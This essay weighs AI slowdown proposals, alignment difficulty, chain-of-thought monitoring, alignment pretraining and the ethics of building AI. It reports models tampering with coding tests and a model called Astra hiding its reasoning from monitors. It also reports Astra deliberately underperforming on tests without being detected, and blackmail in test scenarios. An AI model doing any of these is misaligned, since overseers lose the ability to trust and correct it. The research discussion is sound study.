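Most of the people now calling for a slowdown in AI want something like Asilomar. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

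His most specific proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Suppose each generation takes *g* days to build and the wait is *w* days. If all work on the next generation had to stop during the wait, progress would continue at g / (g + w) of its normal pace:

| Time to build a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
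|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The wait would have little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if AI begins to improve itself quickly, which Amodei wants the wait to prevent. The true effect would be smaller, because people could continue the work with older models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair indication of how much longer a company thinks it can wait if its rivals have to wait too.

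OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before AI crosses each new threshold. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and rises and falls with the model's loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that this leads others to race too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

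None of these proposals is law. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that bills in Congress have largely stalled. The Democrats take control of both houses in January and may pass a bill, though Trump could veto it.

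Trump argues for lighter rules on the grounds that China could catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work, for example by training on the answers of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so an American law could slow both countries for a while without a treaty. The estimate is uncertain and covers only a moderate slowdown. If American companies stopped altogether, Chinese ones would eventually catch up and have nobody left to follow, but they would also have strong reasons to keep going.

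## Does it matter for alignment which kind of AI is built first?

A slower pace would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but how much time they need may depend on the kind of AI. One way to build a capable system is to start with an untrained program and reward it for success, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Another is to start with a language model, which has been trained to predict human writing, and reward it afterwards. AI companies mostly took the second route, partly because people had already put so much text online. If that route made alignment easier, some of the world's safety may be due to chance.

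### Two views of the difficulty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the main difficulties come from capable goal-seeking itself. Training favours good results, but a system could get the same results in training with many different goals, so its makers can't be sure which goals it has. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. A system far more capable than people would therefore probably end up in conflict with them, whether it began as a language model or a game-playing system.

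They don't think training on human text helps much. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the book's website, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and she would predict worse if she did. In the same way, a model could learn to imitate kind people without being kind. The analogy is a good reason not to assume that imitation makes a model humanlike. But the actress has aims of her own, and nobody has shown that a language model has aims separate from those of the character it plays.

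The AI researcher Quintin Pope disagrees with Yudkowsky. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he accepts that very strange minds are possible, but expects systems trained on human writing to end up fairly close to human ones. *Alignment is proven tractable*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the more modest claim that alignment is tractable but not solved, because language models have made it partly possible to explain to a computer what people value. Older arguments about AI risk assumed that nobody could do this.

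In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. Nothing in its training indicated that people race boats to reach the finish. A language model gets this kind of information from its training text, but it may not act on it. Today's models sometimes cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, even though they can explain why that is wrong.

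Human text has clearly helped AI systems understand what people want, and less clearly helped motivate them to act on it. It may also make rewards more useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic situations, and its behaviour also improved in areas they hadn't trained it on. It would be hard even to describe such traits to a program that had only ever played games.

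### Reasoning that people can read

Models like o1 write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a person or another AI can check it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations called this a "new and fragile opportunity" in a joint paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They explain that information in a transformer moves through the layers in one direction. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it back. The longest chain of steps it can carry out is therefore roughly

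steps = layers × tokens written

A model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row before it has to write text. A hard problem may need thousands, so the model writes down intermediate steps and builds on them. People can usually read this text because the model first learned from human writing. The text is also a fairly accurate record of the model's reasoning, because companies have mostly rewarded the final answer rather than the reasoning, so training has done little to make the reasoning look innocent.

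AI models could have developed without reasoning in natural language. An LSTM, for instance, passes hidden information from one word to the next, so it might have had less need to write its reasoning down. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described it as luck that models reason in natural language.

The joint paper lists four ways to lose this advantage:

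- heavy reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English;
- developers could train the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or look nicer;
- training on the final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, since the same network writes both;
- new designs could do more of their reasoning without words.

We may already be losing some of our ability to monitor AI by reading its reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found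 no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and said its findings came largely from tests that pushed Astra in this way. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, which found that Astra was also harder to monitor in the standard tests, where nobody encouraged it to hide anything.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often. If the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to better concealment.

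### Stories about good and bad AI

Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes AI systems that turn against people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects models trained on it. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most writing about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

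The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios matched the invented documents, and others came from a textbook that the documents didn't cover.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
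| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% could mean these small models had little preference either way. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain as chance. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to be helpful assistants. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%. Oddly, the model with the extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so models don't simply copy what they read about.

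In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on the same kind of documents and then trained it to reason. It reports that the documents still made a difference on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, but made no significant difference on average in tests where the model acted as an agent. In most of the chat tests, documents about bad AI helped about as much as documents about good AI, perhaps because both drew the model's attention to the subject.

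Anthropic got better results when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about the company's written principles for its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they report that the model's rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario designed to tempt it fell from 65% to 19%. They also found that gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

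But the effect can be easy to undo. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow a fair charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the two choices differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed just 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so its stated values were a poor guide to its choices.

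Starting earlier may help. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues added short moral reflections to about a tenth of a model's training documents. Models trained on the reflections from the beginning made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas than models trained on them only near the end. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 when the researchers used a larger model and more text. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of the benefit by adding their documents late. The two teams used different documents and tests, and neither used a model close to Astra's size, so it is still unclear how early companies need to start.

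### The same training, run again

Training also involves chance. A number called the *random seed* determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Researchers can change the seed and keep everything else the same, so training is one of the few parts of AI's history that anyone can rerun.

Language models trained with different random seeds mostly turn out alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes, and finds very consistent results apart from a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much such models' predictions of the next word differ. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last change was faster in larger models and never happened in the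 smallest. If the pattern continues, chance should have less effect on what the largest models learn from their text.

Models with similar average scores can behave very differently in situations that training didn't cover. In 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained a language model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On tricky pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%.

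Newer models show similar differences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs, with different seeds, of a model trained to reason in Greek. The model always reasoned in Greek, but the share of questions it failed to answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Safety can vary too, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training).

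Other failures are harder to avoid by luck. A model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to avoid this by varying the training schedule. None of the variations clearly produced a better-behaved model that had learned the narrow task equally well.

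This matters because a company can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once. Suppose a serious flaw appears with one seed in ten. A company that tests three smaller runs would miss it about 73% of the time (0.9³), and even if all three were clean, the large run could still have the flaw.

### Why rival companies' models are alike

Models from different companies also resemble each other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared which items different models represent as similar. More capable models agreed more, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. The paper suggested that models are converging on the same representation of reality. But the agreement between image and text models was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

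Different models also often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and two models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which explains part of this, but the more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

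Rival companies seem to arrive at much the same model, but these results are only weak evidence that the route makes little difference. The companies are no more independent than Darwin and Wallace, who had both read Malthus. They train transformers on many of the same web pages, and sometimes on the answers of each other's models, so their models could easily pick up the same errors.

Kutasov and colleagues note that models from across the industry sometimes misbehaved in tests like the blackmail test. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this from any capable system with a goal to protect. But Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training hadn't covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about AI. Training Claude on better stories improved its behavior, which supports their explanation, at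 least for current models. A stronger test would be to train capable systems on very different data and see whether they misbehave in the same way.

### What competition is likely to remove

A feature can disappear even if everyone agrees that it helps. Readable reasoning is probably the most vulnerable, because writing out every step is slow and expensive. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. With 100 layers and four loops, it could do 400 steps between words instead of 100. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard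 for readable reasoning. Without one, a company that kept its models' reasoning readable could lose customers to a cheaper rival.

Competition is less of a threat to careful choices about training text. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the extra documents made up only about 1% of the training text, though the models trained on them scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general tests of ability. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra included changes to the training data. Companies will probably also keep starting from human writing, because it is a cheap way to teach a model about the world. But they are adding more and more reinforcement learning afterwards, and the charter experiment shows that a small amount of later training can change what a model does.

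Competition also favours independent agents over systems that only answer questions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies want AI employees that can do whatever human employees can. This is the strongest reason to think that Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about where AI development ends up, even if starting with language models was lucky.

The starting point could still have a lasting effect, because today's models help make the next ones. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write conversations about ethical dilemmas as training data, then revise its answers to fit Anthropic's principles. Training on the revised answers cut misbehaviour in their tests to about 1%, compared with 19% without the revision. A model that understands human values fairly well can help teach them to its successors, but it could also pass on unnoticed flaws.

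## Is it already settled whether alignment will succeed?

Random seeds make how a single model turns out partly a matter of chance, but they don't show how much chance is left in whether alignment succeeds overall. Someone who gives alignment a 20% chance of success may think it succeeds in 20% of the ways events could go from here. Or she may think the outcome is nearly settled, with alignment succeeding in either nearly all of those ways or nearly none, and be 20% sure that it's nearly all. Her credence is 20% in both cases, but it matches the objective chance only if the outcome is still open.

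### Three ways to be 20% confident

Suppose three researchers all give alignment a 20% chance. In the table, "nearly all" means 99.9% of possible continuations and "nearly none" means 0.1%.

| View | What the researcher believes | Credence in success | If one continuation succeeds, chance that another does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 20% of continuations succeed | 20% | 20% |
| Settled | 20% chance that nearly all succeed, 80% that nearly none do | 20% | 99.5% |
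| Partly settled | 10% chance that nearly all succeed, 20% that half do, 70% that nearly none do | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what the three researchers disagree about, though nobody can visit another continuation to check. If the outcome is open, success in one continuation is no evidence about whether the next would succeed, but if it's settled, a single success means the problem was almost certainly easy all along.

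They should also expect different things from research. On the settled view, a good enough experiment could reveal years in advance whether alignment will succeed, whereas on the open view, no experiment could move a well-informed forecast far from 20% until more had happened.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the same distinction with an example from physics. The chance that something can travel faster than light is probably more than one in a billion, but this doesn't mean that one photon in every billion does. Either the speed limit holds for every photon or physicists have misunderstood it.

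Soares and the people he was arguing with talked about *branches*, a term from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* gives the example of a photon that reaches a half-silvered mirror and can bounce off or pass through. On the many-worlds view, both happen, in different worlds, so "the photon passed through" is short for "in this world, the photon passed through". Each branch has a weight, which serves as a probability, and "20% of branches" means branches with 20% of the total weight.

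The distinction doesn't depend on the many-worlds interpretation. If only one continuation happens, its objective chance can replace the branch's weight. Someone who thinks physics is deterministic can instead ask how many histories that start out almost like ours end in success.

### Seventy-five coincidences

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposed a way that people who succeed at alignment could protect people elsewhere who fail. The successful ones would run realistic simulations in which a misaligned AI takes over, and give the AI ten real planets if it spares the people on one simulated planet. A misaligned AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would then have a reason to leave humanity alive.

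This works better if successful worlds are fairly common, and Soares had already suggested that they might not be. In remarks that Matolcsi quotes, Soares guessed that success or failure was "grossly overdetermined", meaning that nearly all possible futures end the same way, but he was unsure which way.

He illustrated this with a rough calculation. Suppose success would require 75 coincidences, each as likely as a fair coin landing heads. The chance that all of them happen is

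(1/2)^75 ≈ 2.6 × 10^−23

or about 3 in 10^23. Suppose also that a successful civilisation controls *N* stars, that a share *p* of branches succeeds, and that the AI cares only about how much matter it gets, averaged over branches. The survivors can then offer it at most *p* × *N* stars on average. To buy even one star for the people who failed, they need

p × N ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/N

If *p* is 2^−75, *N* has to be about 4 × 10^22, which is within the range of rough guesses at how many stars a civilisation could ever reach.

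Soares later explained that 2^−75 was only this threshold for buying a star, not an estimate of anyone's odds. But when the others pressed him, he guessed that if Earth is doomed, saving it starting from today would take more than 75 coincidences. He said he hadn't thought about this in detail and could change his mind.

His reason was that if people are nowhere near solving alignment, luck would have to supply roughly as much information as they lack, as if random typing errors had to turn a failing program into a working one. Each missing yes-or-no detail would halve the chance of success.

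Matolcsi answered that the trade didn't depend on the odds of success from today onward. The successful civilisation could have split off from ours 200 years ago, as long as it was similar enough for its people to have the same idea. It could also run more simulations to make up for being rare.

### Births, illnesses and wars

In the discussion under his post, Matolcsi also argued that the world was too chaotic for the chance of success to be as low as 2^−75. Luck could help indirectly, even if nobody found the solution by chance. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development while another country legalised experiments with designer babies, who might grow up to be better researchers. For the chance to be only 2^−75, nearly every route of this kind would have to fail.

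He then applied the argument to Soares's own career. Tiny accidents at conception determined that Soares was born instead of a possible sibling. If all the luck of the past 50 years could change the chance of success by at most 2^−75, then Soares's life's work can't change it by more than that either, and Soares would do more good by paying for bednets against malaria.

A similar argument applies to illness over a single year. Matolcsi thought anyone important to alignment had at least a 0.1% chance each year of dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal. People also lose weeks of work to smaller misfortunes. He concluded that a year in the luckiest tenth contains at least a hundredth of a year more of Soares's work than an average one. If the overall chance of success is 2^−75, it can't average more than ten times that in the luckiest tenth of branches. A hundredth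 of a year's work would then raise the chance of success by at most about 3 in 10^22, and a full year's work by at most about 3 in 10^20.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started from the value of the work instead. Suppose Soares is 35, and that the probability of an AI takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if he had never existed. A single coin toss's worth of luck 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like him was born. That toss would then change the probability of a takeover by 1 in 10 billion, which is about 4 trillion times 2^−75.

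Greenblatt also tried a shorter period. Ten tosses' worth of luck ten years ago might have spared Soares an illness and given him an extra week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, that week is worth

1 / (52 × 20) × 1 / 10 billion ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

The chance that all ten tosses come up right is 1 in 1,024, so this route adds about 1 in 10^16 to the overall chance of success. That increase, from one week of one person's work, is still more than 3 million times 2^−75.

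Soares agreed that the starting date matters a lot. He thought fewer than 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, because different people would have been born. But he thought nothing would help people who could already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. He didn't know when the point of no return would come, but guessed it would be weeks, months or years before the end, not decades.

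His concession was limited, because he doubted that even 1% of the branches that split off in the last 12,000 years succeed if our civilisation fails. But a chance below 1% could still be far larger than 2^−75.

### Is everyday chance quantum?

These arguments hold only if molecular-scale accidents can grow large enough to determine who is born or falls ill. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, go further and claim that quantum chance underlies every successful everyday use of probability.

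They start with billiard balls. Quantum physics doesn't allow a ball to have an exact position and an exact speed at the same time, and each collision magnifies the uncertainty. If balls of radius *r* travel a distance *l* between collisions, the uncertainty grows at each collision by a factor of

1 + 2l / r

For balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel one metre between collisions, the factor is about 70. The uncertainty starts at about 5 × 10^−17 metres, much less than the width of an atomic nucleus. After eight collisions it is

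5.1 × 10^−17 × 70^8 ≈ 0.03 metres

which is as large as the radius of a ball, so quantum chance then has a say in which ball it hits next. The times below follow from the speeds that Albrecht and Phillips assume.

| System | Growth per collision | Collisions until quantum chance dominates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air molecules | About 4,000 times | Fewer than 1 | Within a billionth of a second |
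| Water molecules | About 5 times | Fewer than 1 | Within a trillionth of a second or so |
| Billiard balls | 70 times | 8 | 8 seconds |
| Bumper cars | 5 times | 25 | 100 seconds |

Real balls and cars slow down, unlike those in this model, so a real game would often end before quantum chance had much effect. The result for air and water matters more, because water constantly jostles the molecules that living things depend on.

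Albrecht and Phillips use a coin toss to illustrate how this noise could reach everyday life. The nerve signals that trigger a toss vary in timing by about a thousandth of a second, possibly because jostled molecules open and close channels in the nerve cells. For a coin one centimetre across, they calculate that this changes the coin's rotation in the air by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails. They call this a plausibility argument, and the result depends on details such as the coin's size. With the same formula, the rotation of an American quarter, which is 2.4 centimetres across, would vary by only about a fifth of a turn, so the timing would change the outcome of some tosses but not others.

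The physicist Sean Carroll suggested betting on the millionth digit of π as a counterexample. Someone who hasn't looked up the digit can reasonably give each possibility a credence of 10%, but no quantum event could have made the digit different. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the chance in such a bet comes from how people choose which digit of π to bet on. They accept that a single good counterexample would refute their claim, but say they haven't found one.

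The difficulty of alignment may be fixed, like a digit of π, rather than random, like a coin toss. If a training method can't produce an aligned system, it probably can't do so in any branch. Chance enters when companies choose which method to try, as it does when gamblers choose which digit of π to bet on. Albrecht and Phillips also say their claim doesn't cover a scientist's credence in a theory. So even if they are right about coins and dice, a 20% credence that alignment is easy needn't correspond to any quantum chance.

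### From molecules to history

A molecular disturbance takes time to grow into something a historian would notice. Meteorologists generally think that a tiny change in the air can alter the weather across a continent in about two weeks. A change in the weather then affects who travels, who catches a cold and when couples conceive. Chance also affects births more directly, because how parents' genes mix in eggs and sperm depends on the random motion of molecules.

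Within a year of a small disturbance, then, many of the babies born would probably be different people. They would need at least 20 years to become researchers or ministers. If transformative AI is five years away, new births will hardly affect it, and chance would have to change the outcome through events affecting people who are already adults, such as illnesses, accidents, chance meetings and close votes. This is a good reason to agree with Soares that the outcome is more settled over years than over decades.

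But five years is long enough for a war or a pandemic, and either could delay AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance that luck delays AI by several years, and only a one-in-a-million chance that a doomed world uses that delay to solve alignment. The chance of both is 1 in 100 million, which is about 400 trillion times Soares's threshold of 2^−75. These numbers are invented, but together they would have to be too high by that factor to bring the result down to the threshold. Matolcsi therefore seems right that 2^−75 is too low for most worlds that still have several years left, even ones that are very likely to fail.

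### Does a tiny chance make the work pointless?

Soares rejected the comparison with bednets. He asked whether someone in a deterministic universe, who didn't know if it would survive, should give up just because the answer was fixed. Every outcome in that universe has an objective chance of 0% or 100%, but a pedestrian who sees a lorry coming should still step back, because her decision helps determine whether she lives.

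Matolcsi's argument is partly right. If alignment has a 2^−75 chance of success with Soares working on it, his work can't have added more than 2^−75. At odds that low, he could do more good by providing bednets.

Alignment could be extremely unlikely to fail and still depend on the work people do. A city's tap water is almost certain to be safe tomorrow because engineers treat it, and no plausible run of bad luck would keep all of them at home. The water's safety therefore depends heavily on their work and hardly at all on luck.

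An objective chance also depends on what people are likely to do, so it doesn't limit what they could do. If a worldwide halt would almost certainly prevent a disaster, but governments are extremely unlikely to agree to one, the chance of success is tiny even though a solution exists. Soares said he was still unsure how well the public would respond to argument and how sensibly governments would then act.

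Most importantly, Soares doesn't know which world he's in, so he has to average over the possibilities. Take the researcher from the first table who thinks the outcome is partly settled, and suppose her work makes a difference only if the outcome is in the balance:

| How hard alignment is | Her credence | What her work adds to the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | Almost nothing |
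| In the balance | 20% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Extremely hard | 70% | Almost nothing |

On average, her work adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, or 1 in 5,000, however tiny that chance is in the bottom row. Even if her credence in the middle row were only 1 in 10,000, her work would still add 1 in 10 million. Believing that the outcome is probably settled makes the work less valuable, but only in proportion to how much it lowers her credence that the outcome is undecided, not by a factor like 2^−75.

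This also limits what Greenblatt's example proves. He noted that his 1 in 10 billion was an average over possibilities where Soares is very helpful and others where he isn't. It could come from a one-in-a-million credence that the outcome is still undecided, multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 effect if it is. Anyone who thinks the work is worthwhile must therefore give some credence to worlds where effort can change the outcome, but can still think the rest are hopeless. Soares agreed that his reason to act comes from the worlds that aren't hopeless.

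They disagreed less about whether to work on alignment than the argument about bednets makes it seem. But they still disagreed about how unlikely success is in the hopeless worlds, which matters for Matolcsi's trade. Greenblatt admitted that even if 1 branch in 10 billion succeeded, its survivors would be in a poor position to bargain.

### What would leave the outcome open

Chance matters most if alignment is moderately difficult. If the methods that companies already use are good enough, alignment succeeds in nearly every continuation, whoever is in charge. If nobody could find a working method even in a century, it fails in nearly every continuation that includes very powerful AI. The difficulty depends partly on the kind of AI that companies build, so some of it may once have depended on chance but be settled now.

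A moderately difficult problem can still have a nearly certain outcome if the timing isn't close. Suppose safety researchers need to finish before very powerful AI arrives, and that luck moves the gap between the two dates by about a year in either direction. If the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the results are:

| How late the research would be on average | Continuations in which it is ready in time |
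|---|---|
| Not late at all | 50% |
| 1 year | 16% |
| 3 years | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 years | About 1 in 10^23 |

Research would have to run almost ten years late on average for the chance to fall to 2^−75. The real figures in the lower rows should be higher, because a normal distribution makes very large delays almost impossible, while wars and depressions sometimes happen. But the upper rows show how quickly a small shortfall makes success unlikely. A modest delay helps most when the shortfall is small. One extra year raises the chance from 16% to 50% if the research would be a year late, but to only about 3 in 100,000 if it would be five years late.

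The number of people who decide also matters. Suppose the head of a laboratory decides alone whether to pause when a model behaves dangerously, and has a 60% chance of pausing. If nine people vote instead, each with an independent 60% chance of choosing to pause, the majority does so 73% of the time. With 101 people, it does so about 98% of the time, so the result is almost settled even though each person's choice is still uncertain. If each person had only a 40% chance of choosing to pause, the group of 101 would pause about 2% of the time.

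Because only a handful of companies are at the frontier, a few people make many of the important decisions, and an illness or a bad night's sleep could affect one of those decisions. A larger group is more predictable only if its members make up their own minds. If they copy whoever speaks first, a hundred people can be as unpredictable as one. In the Music Lab experiment, listeners who could see what others in their group had chosen made different songs popular in different groups.

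## If someone else would build it anyway, does that change what one should do?

Some of the few people who make the big decisions about AI say they build it because others would build it without them. The step from "this will happen anyway" to "so I may take part" needs three premises:

1. Somebody will build transformative AI whatever I do.
2. My taking part won't change its date or form for the worse.
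3. If I take part, I can improve the result.

Someone who does no harm by taking part may do so, and someone who can also improve the result perhaps should.

### Mechanize and Anthropic

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize rely most on the claim that the outcome is fixed. They write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. They thereby concede that people can change the date, so they also argue that sooner is better because automation could bring cures that extend billions of lives.

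Barnett was less optimistic in an article from earlier in 2025, quoted by Drago, in which he guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Mechanize expects taxes and redistribution to share out the wealth. If governments need time to prepare for that, a delay has benefits as well as drawbacks, and the inevitability of automation doesn't show which are larger.

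Anthropic relies more on improving the result. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of principles for its models, calls the company's strategy a bet. The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier rather than leaving it to developers who care less about safety.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the scientific reasons for studying large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

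Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that a successful safe company can make its rivals safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff.

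Anthropic's argument is weakest on when the technology gets built. In 2023 the company recognised that safety research on large models could speed up a dangerous technology, and said it generally didn't publish work that makes models more capable. But a company can also speed up its rivals just by being ahead of them, as Amodei concedes. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and that it later did. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. This is a reason to want outsiders to check the company's argument, though it doesn't refute it.

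### How much difference does one person make?

A person's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happens and what would have happened without her. Suppose a laboratory hires a researcher who does 100 units of work a year, and the runner-up would have done 90. Her counterfactual effect on the laboratory's output is 10 units a year, not 100.

Her effect on the whole field is usually larger. The runner-up takes a job at another laboratory, which no longer needs its own second choice, and so on down the line until somebody ends up outside AI. If she quits, employers have to raise pay to attract a replacement, and at the higher pay they hire slightly fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay attracts *s*% more workers and makes employers want *d*% fewer. One person's departure then shrinks the field's workforce by

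d / (s + d)

of a person. With *d* at 1, this is 0.2 if workers are easy to attract (*s* = 4) and 0.67 if they are scarce (*s* = 0.5). Replacement is complete only if people will join in unlimited numbers at the current pay.

Drago thinks AI researchers are unusually scarce. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after a refusal, reportedly offered half a billion more. A few such people are very hard to replace, but most employees aren't. Researchers may also be getting easier to replace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed this was largely due to help from AI itself, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

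### Does responsibility disappear in a crowd?

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who badly needs work. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. George would slow the research by accepting, so if only counterfactual effects mattered, he should take the job. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because George cares about what he himself does, not just how much research gets done.

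Counting effects one person at a time can also give absurd results. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

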